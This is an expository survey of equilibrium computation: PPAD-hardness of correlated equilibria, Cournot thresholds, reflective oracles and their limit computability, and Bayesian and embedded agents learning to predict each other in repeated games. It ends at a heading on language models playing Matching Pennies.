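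The proof relies on fixed sets, which generalize fixed points. A fixed set of a map f is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. A single fixed point is a fixed set, and so is a cycle. For example, if f rotates a disc by a third of a turn, its only fixed point is the centre, but the corners of an equilateral triangle centred there also form a fixed set.

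Fixed sets can be connected with games through a game in which one player chooses a point x and the other chooses a point y. The first player tries to match y, and the second tries to match f(x). Each loses the square of its distance from its target, so its best choice is the average position of its target, given what the mediator told it. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x is therefore an average of recommended y's, and each recommended y is an average of images f(x). The recommended x's then form a fixed set, so anyone who can compute a correlated equilibrium can compute a fixed set.

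This result matters only if fixed sets are hard to find. Anagnostides and his co-authors showed that they are by slowing the map down, so that it moves each point only a small fraction α of the way to f(x). The slowed map has the same fixed points, but any short cycle it has must be tiny. The steps around a cycle add up to zero, and because f is continuous, steps from neighbouring points are almost equal. Each step must therefore be almost zero, so the cycle lies next to a fixed point. A general fixed set needs a stronger argument, because its points may be averages of distant images. The proof runs many copies of the map at different speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them, which forces a near-fixed point in at least one copy. The AI model GPT-6.0 Astra supplied this multi-speed argument.

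A longer list allows a smaller error. Starting anywhere and applying f repeatedly gives a sequence of points x₁, x₂, …, x_T. Their images are the same points shifted by one place, so the two lists differ only at the ends. With equal weights, the sequence is a fixed set with an error of roughly 1/T, so an error of 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred points. Finding a list of T points with an error much smaller than 1/T is hard.

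Learning has a similar limit. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that when strategies have d coordinates, every learning rule may need a number of rounds exponential in d to push swap regret below some inverse power of d. The proof requires no unproved assumption. For a fixed error ε, polynomial-time methods exist, but their running time grows exponentially in 1/ε. Ordinary no-regret learning can still reach coarse correlated equilibria, as well as equilibria in which players consider only linear changes to their recommended strategy. The difficulty comes from ensuring that no player can gain from any possible departure from the mediator's recommendation.

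Games with several moves raise the same problem. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves, as in poker, where players may not know everything that has happened. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, consider a mediator who tells each player a complete plan before play begins. They showed in November that finding an exact equilibrium of this kind is in PPAD for any number of players. Their method starts from a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, reduces it to a short list of combinations of plans, and corrects the probabilities with a linear program. For two players, the problem is PPAD-complete if the list must stay below a certain length. When each player has 30 yes-or-no decisions, that length is 31 × 31 = 961 combinations. Nobody has shown that the problem is hard without the limit, so a fast algorithm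 that lists more combinations may still exist.

A Markov game moves between states, and the players' actions determine both their payoffs and the next state. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (July 2026), Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues studied mediators whose recommendations depend only on the current state. They proved that approximating even a coarse correlated equilibrium to within a small fixed error is PPAD-complete in this case. This holds with two players and two actions each, even if only one of the players controls the next state. The value of moving to a state depends on what the mediator will recommend there, which can depend on the value of coming back, so these dependencies can form loops like those in a circuit of gates. If the mediator may draw a random number at the start and let it influence every later recommendation, no-regret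 learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently.

A fixed final round removes the loops, because an analyst can start at the end and work backwards. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this still needs care if players see their whole plan in advance. Suppose player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or continue to a game where each player chooses Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they differ, both earn 0. A mediator who flips a coin between the two matching outcomes gives player 1 an average of 1.5, so continuing looks better than stopping. But if player 1 sees in advance that its plan is to choose Stravinsky, it knows it will earn only 1 by continuing, so it stops.

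The remedy is to use, at every stage, a correlated equilibrium in which a player's expected payoff is the same whichever action the mediator recommends. Players then learn nothing about future payoffs from the plan. To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm solves a linear program for every combination of payoff levels on a grid. A grid spacing of 0.01 requires about 10,000 programs for two players and ten billion for five. For a fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. With many players or an exponentially small error, the problem is PPAD-hard again, at least if the mediator draws its recommendations for different states independently.

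### Firms that share several markets

Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi (2026), in *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, found exactly where an ordinary economic model changes from computationally easy to hard. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to sell, and the price in each market falls as total supply rises. Each firm can sell in several markets, and its costs may depend on how it divides its output among them. Each market's demand curve, which gives the price at each level of supply, is a polynomial that slopes down more steeply as supply grows.

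When a rival sells more, the price falls and the demand curve may become steeper, which hurts firms with large sales most. The speed of this steepening is the ratio of the percentage increase in the curve's slope to a small percentage increase in supply. If this ratio is below 2 + 4/(h − 1), where h is the number of firms in the market, known algorithms quickly find an equilibrium, because when all firms change their output at once, the changes in their marginal profits do not, on balance, reinforce the movement. If the demand curve is a polynomial, the ratio cannot exceed 2 for degree three, 4 for degree four or 6 for degree five.

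| Firms per market | Safe limit for the ratio | Highest degree that stays easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Any |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 3 |

One degree beyond the last column, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed error. With demand curves of degree four, for example, the problem is easy if each market has at most three firms but hard if a fourth is allowed. Hajiaghayi and Mahdavi proved the hardness result by linking markets in a chain so that one firm strongly affects another but is little affected in return, which let them reproduce a network game known to be hard. Once a fourth firm is allowed, no algorithm can be fast on all such industries unless PPAD is easy. The hard cases involve specially chosen costs and chains of markets, however, so not every industry with a fourth firm is hard to analyse.

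The form of the costs matters as much as the number of firms. If each firm's costs depend only on its total production, a polynomial-time algorithm works for every degree and any number of firms. It gives each firm a charge per unit and adjusts the charges until every firm would sell about as much as it would produce. This case includes a firm that makes everything in one plant and pays nothing for delivery, but not a firm whose cost of supplying one city depends on how much it ships to another.

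## Reflective oracles and why no program can compute one

Players might also reach an equilibrium by reasoning, if each could work out what the others will do. Suppose Even and Odd are programs with unlimited computing time, and each has a copy of the other's code. Each could try to predict the other by running that code. If both start this way, Even simulates Odd simulating Even, and so on without end, so neither program ever puts down a coin.

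Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly in Matching Pennies and play to win, however they make their predictions. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) cites the economist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine can predict other machines perfectly, but not while also playing against them.

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute. A halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, would let Even predict ordinary programs but not an opponent that also uses the halting oracle. So the players need an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

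### Two conditions and a liar

Fallenstein and colleagues define such an oracle by its answers to queries. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
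- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call is independent of the others, even when a program repeats the same query.

These conditions assume that M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1. A more general version covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but in between it may give any answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) also requires a single point, say 0.4, at which the answers switch from 1 to 0. A program can then find this point to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the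 interval that contains it.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 (yes) with probability r, this liar program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is above 1/2, the liar outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0. That would make r equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If r is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, which would make r equal to 1, again a contradiction. So r must be exactly 1/2. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the oracle may answer randomly because this probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

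### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof treats the oracle as one infinitely long list of numbers. For every query, the list has the probability that the oracle answers 1. For every program, it has a value that is meant to be the probability that the program outputs 1. A program that is partly finished counts as a separate program. A map then revises the whole list at once:

- A program that stops with output 1 gets the value 1, and one that stops with output 0 gets the value 0.
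- If a program's next step is an ordinary calculation, it gets the current value of the program it turns into.
- If the next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, it gets the average of the two programs it might turn into, weighted by the coin's or the oracle's current probabilities.
- A query gets 1 if its program's current value is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

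If the map can leave a list unchanged, the list describes a reflective oracle. The rules for programs make each value consistent with the program's first step, then with its first two steps, and so on. The rule for queries restates the oracle's two conditions.

Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly, because the last rule allows a range of results. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers such maps if the allowed results always form a nonempty convex set and limits of allowed results are also allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues used a version of it for infinitely many dimensions.

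This proof gives even less guidance than Nash's. Nash's map involves finitely many numbers, so an analyst can at least search a grid for an approximate fixed point. This proof involves infinitely many, and any program can consult the oracle about any other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the proof is nonconstructive and uses the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Something like a fixed-point theorem seems unavoidable, because *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) derives Brouwer's theorem from the existence of reflective oracles.

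### Choosing an action with one query

An agent with a reflective oracle can find its best action without simulating anyone. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. Let u₀ and u₁ be the values of the two outcomes to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a comparison program E that works out both outcomes and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. If $20 is worth 1 to the agent and $15 is worth 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. If the outcomes are uncertain, the same query compares their average values. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

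The agent makes one call to the oracle and stops, without ever running E, so E can safely contain other agents of the same kind. The oracle also handles ties. Wyeth and colleagues note that an agent cannot always find the best action by computing each action's value more precisely, because no finite precision can establish that two values are exactly equal. Ties are common in games, since a player who mixes at equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it uses.

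In Matching Pennies, count a win as 1, a loss as 0 and heads as action 1. If Odd plays heads with probability q, Even earns q on average from heads and 1 − q from tails, so Even's comparison program outputs 1 with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2, which is q. Even is in effect asking the oracle whether Odd plays heads more than half the time, and Odd is asking whether Even plays tails more than half the time. The oracle can answer both consistently only by giving each player each answer half the time, so both players play heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only equilibrium.

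Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this works for any number of players. Agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for their comparison programs. The conditions require that no agent takes an action that is worse on average than its alternative, which is also what defines a Nash equilibrium. The agents toss no coins, so the randomness in their mixed strategies comes entirely from the oracle's answers. Calls to the oracle therefore have to be independent. If repeated calls gave the same answer, Odd could make the same call as Even, learn which face Even was about to show, and show the other one.

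### One oracle for every equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues also showed that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to it. In an example from Nash, two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. This game has three equilibria. One reflective oracle leads both players to choose A, another leads both to choose B, and a third answers each player at random.

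Players who share an oracle therefore need not work out which equilibrium to play, because the oracle's answers already determine one. If one player's oracle led to A and the other's led to B, each would be certain that they would match, and both would lose 10. Even the same oracle may lead to A when the game is written as one set of programs and to B when it is written as another, since its answers are about programs rather than games.

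Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem assumes that players already know one another's expectations. A shared oracle gives the players this knowledge but does not explain how real players could acquire it. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for humans. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

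### Why no program can compute the answers

Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to any given query. Then we could write a program D that does this calculation for the query "does D output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

D tosses no coins and always stops, so it outputs 1 with probability either 0 or 1. The oracle must therefore answer this query with certainty, and an estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell which answer it gives. D then outputs the opposite of that answer, which makes the oracle wrong, so no such program exists. Leike and colleagues use this argument to prove a related result and note that it also shows reflective oracles are not computable.

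The liar does not cause this contradiction, because it receives only one random answer. D calculates the probability of each answer, which it could not learn for certain from any number of calls.

A randomised program could not compute the oracle either. If it produced answers with the right probabilities and was certain to stop, an ordinary program could calculate those probabilities by working through the possible sequences of coin tosses. Tolerating small errors would not remove the contradiction. Even if the oracle only had to be right when the true probability is at least 0.1 away from the threshold, it would still have to be right about D, whose probability is always 1/2 away.

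### A search that converges

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit computable, meaning that for any query, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer. The program lists all possible queries and searches a tree of partial oracles. At level k, a partial oracle gives answer probabilities for the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. At level 10, for example, each of the ten queries has 1,025 possible probabilities, so there are about 10³⁰ partial oracles.

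At each level the search does the following:

1. It runs the programs in the first k queries for k steps, using the partial oracle to answer their calls. It slightly understates the probability of each answer to allow for rounding, and a program that needs more steps or asks about a later query produces no output.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the outputs so far. These are lower bounds on the true probabilities, so if a program already outputs 1 with probability above its threshold, the partial oracle must answer 1. The same applies to 0. If any answer breaks this rule, the search rejects the partial oracle.
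3. If the partial oracle passes, the search moves down a level, where it adds an answer for one more query and may change each earlier answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
4. If every continuation fails, the search goes back up and tries a different branch.

Suppose the liar's query is second in the list and the search first tries the answer 1. Later changes to this answer add up to less than 1/4, so it stays above 3/4. If the liar takes 20 steps to finish, the search finds no conflict with this answer until level 20. At that level the liar outputs 0 well over half the time, so the answer must be 0. Every continuation then fails, and the search has to return to level 2 and try a different answer.

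The search never runs out of branches, because rounding the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every level. Each level has only finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely often and eventually settles on one branch up to that level. The answers along the resulting path converge to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but it relies on the earlier nonconstructive proof to show that a path exists. Wyeth and colleagues extended the search to programs with more than two possible outputs.

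### What limit computability leaves out

Someone who stops the search at level 1,000 has a guess for every query so far but doesn't know whether the search will later reject the whole branch. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines limit computability as convergence "with no computable rate of convergence required". For reflective oracles, no computable rate can exist. If a program could calculate how long to wait for an answer accurate to within 1/3, the oracle would be computable, and D would contradict it.

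The halting problem is limit computable too. A program can guess that another program will never stop, and change its guess if the other program does stop. The guess is eventually right in every case, but this does not solve the halting problem. Leike and colleagues write that their results allow for computable approximations and suggest practical approaches. Convergence alone is weak support for practical approaches, because it puts no limit on how long the guesses stay wrong.

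Stopping early is a particular problem when several agents rely on the same oracle. Two agents that run the same search but stop at different levels may end up with guesses from different branches, and these may lead to different equilibria.

This oracle is also no harder to compute than the halting problem. A machine with a halting oracle can check whether the search will ever go back past a given level, so it can calculate the reflective oracle's answers to any accuracy. But Leike and colleagues proved that programs cannot use the limit computable oracle to decide which programs stop. If they could, they could compute the oracle's own probabilities and contradict it as D does.

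Some reflective oracles are not even limit computable. An oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never stops. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the oracle's answers about such programs can encode any probability distribution over infinite sequences, however hard that distribution is to compute.

### Finite sets of queries

These problems arise because the oracle must answer questions about every program. Fallenstein and colleagues also considered a finite set of n queries whose programs ask only about other queries in the set and make at most B calls each. They showed how to turn any such set into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which any equilibrium gives the oracle's answers.

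Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. This player earns p, the query's threshold, if it plays 0. If it plays 1, it earns on average the probability that the query's program outputs 1. It therefore plays 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below, and may mix if the two are equal. The comparator gate in the proof of PPAD-hardness behaves the same way, including the free choice in a tie.

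A program may make the same query several times and needs an independent answer each time, so each main player has B copies. Each copy and an auxiliary player play a variant of Matching Pennies whose payoffs also depend on the main player's action. At equilibrium, these payoffs force the copy to use the same probabilities as the main player.

For the liar, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player earns 1/2 from playing 0 and 1 − r from playing 1, and the only equilibrium has r = 1/2. Another program makes the liar's query about itself twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − r², which must equal 1/2, so r is 1/√2. The probability that the oracle answers 1 can therefore be irrational even when a program makes only one distinct query.

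### What this implies for PPAD-hardness

Fallenstein and colleagues do not discuss how long it takes to find these answers. The following is an inference from their theorems and the hardness results for games, and it depends on how accurate the answers must be and how the queries are written.

Suppose each player in a network has two actions and its payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Each player's comparison program needs only a small payoff table, one oracle call for each neighbour and one coin toss. A network of 1,000 players becomes 1,000 short programs with one query about each, and reflective answers to these queries are an equilibrium.

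Exact answers can be irrational, so suppose instead that the oracle has to be right only when a program's probability differs from the threshold by more than ε. The comparison program halves differences in payoff, so players then use only actions whose payoff is within 2ε of the best. Since finding a δ-Nash equilibrium of such networks is PPAD-hard for any fixed δ below 1/2, finding the oracle's answers is PPAD-hard for any fixed ε below 1/4.

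The reverse also holds if the programs run in polynomial time and each makes at most a fixed number of oracle calls and coin tosses. The game that Fallenstein and colleagues build from these programs then has a short description, and finding an approximate equilibrium of it is in PPAD. Approximating a reflective oracle for queries about such programs is therefore exactly as hard as approximating a Nash equilibrium.

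Queries about programs that toss more coins can be much harder to answer. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes oracles that answer questions only about programs within a time limit, and shows that a single query can replace a search through all possible solutions. For example, a program could toss 30 coins to choose values for the 30 variables of a 3-SAT problem, and output 1 if they satisfy every condition. It outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2³⁰ if a solution exists, and never otherwise, so one query with a threshold of 1/2³¹ tells the two cases apart. Answering such queries is therefore NP-hard.

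This does not conflict with the argument that computing an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Turning the query into a game would require putting the program's output probability into the payoffs, and calculating that probability already reveals whether a solution exists. The query also requires an accuracy of about one part in two billion. If an error of 0.01 were acceptable, running the program tens of thousands of times would be enough.

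The time limit has to cover whole chains of queries. If it applied to each program separately, a program could simulate a long calculation for n steps and then query the oracle about a copy of itself with a much larger n. The copy could do the same, until one copy finished the calculation and passed the result back along the chain. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* avoids this with a single limit for all the programs in a chain, which makes the oracle computable. A commenter on the post notes that its existence proof is not yet rigorous but expects it to work.

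A weaker form of the argument about D still applies to these oracles. If a program could compute the oracle's answers well within the time limit, D could compute them too and then output the opposite. Computing the oracle must therefore take at least about as long as the time limit, so agents that need most of that time for their own decisions cannot also compute the oracle that predicts them.

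## Agents that learn to predict one another

The agents that use a reflective oracle to find an equilibrium know one another's programs from the start, but players usually have to infer each other's strategies from what they see. A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy its opponent might be using, and updates these probabilities after every round. It then does whatever maximises its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

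Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that such players learn to predict each other and come to play an approximate equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the player's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The condition is hard to meet because those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs.

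### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

The theorem is about a game that the players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others', sees every action, and gives later rounds less weight than earlier ones. A strategy is a plan for the whole repeated game.

If a player gives its opponent's true strategy a prior probability of w, its forecasts give every sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. This limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the expected prediction losses over all rounds add up to at most ln(1/w), where the loss is a standard measure of the gap between forecast and true probabilities. If w is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. Each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to this total, so the player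 makes fewer than 700 such forecasts on average, however long the game lasts.

A player's forecasts can be accurate about what happens but wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. For example, it may cooperate because it wrongly expects its opponent to punish defection, and never find out because it never defects. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games, some approximate Nash equilibrium leads to nearly the same play despite such mistakes. Everyone can see who deviated, so one can construct equilibrium strategies that respond to each deviation as the deviator expected.

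The players end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may be very different from an equilibrium of a single round. Kalai and Lehrer's result is for infinitely repeated games. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that the same condition does not imply approximate Nash play when the game is long but finite, and describes the condition as a coordination assumption. Kalai and Lehrer's players are uncoupled, since they do not know each other's payoffs, so the theorem instead assumes that their beliefs and strategies are already compatible.

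### How tit-for-tat breaks consistent beliefs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose they repeat the game forever and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

A player using the strategy "cooperate until round t" cooperates until round t arrives or someone defects, and then defects forever. The class of these strategies also includes never defecting first. If a player thinks its opponent is 90 per cent likely to be using "cooperate until round 10" and 10 per cent likely never to defect first, its best plan is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect in round 9. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its best plan is to cooperate until the opponent defects.

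Both plans belong to the class, and any other beliefs about which strategy in the class the opponent is using also have a best response in the class. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so cooperating gains nothing. Until then, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. So if both players give every strategy in the class a positive probability, their beliefs contain a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

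Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks this consistency. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous action. Suppose a player gives probability 0.8 to "cooperate until round 10", 0.2 to tit-for-tat, and almost nothing to the rest. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. If the opponent also defects in round 10, the player keeps defecting. If the opponent cooperates, it is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat, so the player cooperates in round 11, accepting a payoff of 0 to restore cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because tit-for-tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperation after a defection.

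Adding the missing plan to the class does not solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the opponent must then allow for the new plan, and the opponent's own best response can then fall outside the class, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its plans others will follow. Finding a large class of this kind is known as the grain of truth problem.

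### Why prediction and rationality conflict

John Nachbar proved that this difficulty arises in a wide range of repeated games, including Matching Pennies. Wyeth and colleagues restate his result as four requirements that no class of strategies can meet together:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
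- Purity: for every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player has an approximate best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see when Even's strategy is deterministic. Odd can then copy that strategy with heads and tails swapped, and so show the opposite face every time. Even would match Odd's coin if it learned to predict this strategy and responded well, so it must fail to do one or the other. Purity extends the argument to randomised strategies by providing deterministic ones that resemble them.

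*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example of how natural beliefs can fail. Two players who care only about the current round each believe that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. Each responds by choosing the face with the higher expected payoff, so neither is tossing a coin.

Their own impossibility result makes no assumptions about the players' priors. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which faces the coins show, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. If both players were certain to play particular faces and both predicted this, the loser would switch. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only if both faces have exactly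 the same expected payoff.

Suppose player B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if its payoffs satisfy one exact equation. If those payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, they satisfy it with probability zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so B has finitely many possible forecasts, and the probability that any of them makes B indifferent is still zero.

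The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every action, with a small random amount added to each payoff once, before play begins. If these amounts are small enough, with probability one some player never learns to predict and play never comes close to equilibrium. More exactly, the squared errors, averaged over rounds, do not shrink to zero. This holds for any learning rule based on observed actions and for players who plan ahead. Planning ahead makes the proof harder because players might be indifferent between actions for reasons other than the current round's payoffs.

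The result depends on exact optimisation, since a player willing to accept a slightly lower payoff could still randomise. It also concerns the players' forecasts of each other. Foster and Young note that the overall frequencies of play can still approach an equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play in Matching Pennies. An outside observer could then predict those frequencies even though the players keep mispredicting each other.

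### A class that contains its own best responses

In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed a much larger class of strategies, all those that a program can compute with access to a particular reflective oracle. No program can compute such an oracle, but the class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, such as tit-for-tat.

The class contains its own best responses. Its programs can be listed, so a player can give each one a positive probability, and the resulting mixture is also a strategy in the class. The best response to that mixture is in the class too, because an agent with the oracle can compare two actions with a single query. Each player's prior therefore gives positive probability to the other players' best responses.

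Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. One strategy in the class goes through the list of programs and, in round t, queries the oracle for what program t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round the first strategy takes an action that the deterministic strategy would not take.

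Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because the payoffs here must be computable, whereas the random amounts in the theorem can be any real numbers. The oracle can also adjust its answers about programs that never stop, which can make two actions exactly equal in value. Requiring computable payoffs is reasonable for software, which stores payoffs with finitely many digits. The exact ties are harder to justify outside the theory, because they depend on all the players sharing one oracle.

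The 2016 paper suggested that this class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the original authors, proved it in August 2025 by constructing the mixture explicitly. They also corrected a claim that all players must know the others are Bayesian.

Their theorem applies to computable, infinitely repeated games in which all the players are Bayesian and use this mixture to predict one another. It states that for every ε > 0, with probability one, play eventually stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future therefore end up choosing heads close to half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

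### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Players who do not know the game need more than a grain of truth. Suppose an agent can stay in a room where it earns 0.5 per round, or go through a door that locks behind it. It gives probability 0.4 to earning 1 per round beyond the door, and 0.6 to earning nothing. Going through has an expected payoff of 0.4 per round, so a Bayesian agent stays. If the room beyond the door does pay 1, the agent earns 0.5 less per round than it could, forever, even though its prior gave the truth a probability of 0.4.

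Wrong beliefs about untried actions do no lasting harm in repeated games with known payoffs, but here they can keep an agent from ever learning that an untried action is better. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. The agent in the example has a 40 per cent chance of trying the door each time it picks.

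This gives limit-computable strategies π₁, …, πₙ such that, for every computable game with n players, every ε > 0 and every player i, the probability that πᵢ is an ε-best response at round t converges to 1 as t goes to infinity. Wyeth and colleagues restate this result with a more complete proof. The players do not have to know the game, or even that other players exist. Lapses from near-equilibrium play can continue forever as long as they become increasingly unlikely, whereas the theorem for known games guarantees a round after which play stays close to equilibrium.

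The guarantee also compares each strategy with the best one available from the agent's present position. If the room beyond the door is empty, the Thompson sampler will eventually lock itself in and earn nothing. From then on it plays a best response, because no strategy would earn more.

Neither theorem specifies how many rounds convergence takes. Suppose a prior halves a strategy's probability for each extra bit in its program. For an opponent with a one-gigabyte program, the bound on prediction losses allows about 280 billion forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. Learning could be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it. There is also no usable time limit for computing even a single move, because the strategies are only limit computable and nobody can tell when a program's guesses are close to correct.

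### Agents that predict themselves

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues described embedded agents that have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as the others', and treats each action it takes as evidence about which universe it is in. An ordinary Bayesian agent, by contrast, predicts how the world will respond to its actions and treats its own strategy as something separate.

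Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a program that may be a copy of itself. It considers four possible universes. The universe where both players cooperate and the one where both defect each have probability 0.4. The two where only one player cooperates each have probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, it rules out the universes in which it defects, so the chance that the other player cooperates becomes 0.8 and the agent expects to earn 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, it expects to earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. It therefore cooperates, and it would do so whenever the chance that both players choose the same action was above 3/4.

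Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, since either player could earn 3 instead of 2 by changing only its own action. The embedded agent rejects that comparison because it does not expect the other player's action to stay the same. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it resembles the way current AI models predict sequences, though neither reason settles which theory is right.

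The difference disappears if an agent's prior treats its own strategy and the rest of the world as independent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the prior should not treat them this way, because similar agents are common. For example, several AI agents may run on the same base model. A universe with similar agents also takes less information to describe. They proved that a prior favouring short descriptions always links the agent's strategy to its environment.

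Embedded agents face a stronger form of the grain of truth problem, because their beliefs must give positive probability to a universe that contains the agents themselves. One solution again uses reflective oracles. Meulemans and colleagues also introduced an alternative to the oracle, the reflective universal inductor, and proved that it exists. It is a general prediction method that can consistently predict universes containing agents that use the same method.

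If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, embedded agents in a repeated game converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. This is a weaker basis for prediction than Nash equilibrium, because predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing its prior as well as the game. For example, an agent may keep cooperating because it believes that if it defected, its opponent would defect in the same round, and it never tests that belief as long as it cooperates.

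## What AI agents do when they play against each other

Researchers have run many experiments in which AI agents play games, set prices or share resources, but few test whether play reaches an equilibrium. Such a test has to establish both that behaviour has stopped changing and how much each agent could gain if it alone changed strategy. Game theorists call the sum of these gains NashConv. Most experiments record profits, completed jobs or wins instead.

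### Language models in Matching Pennies

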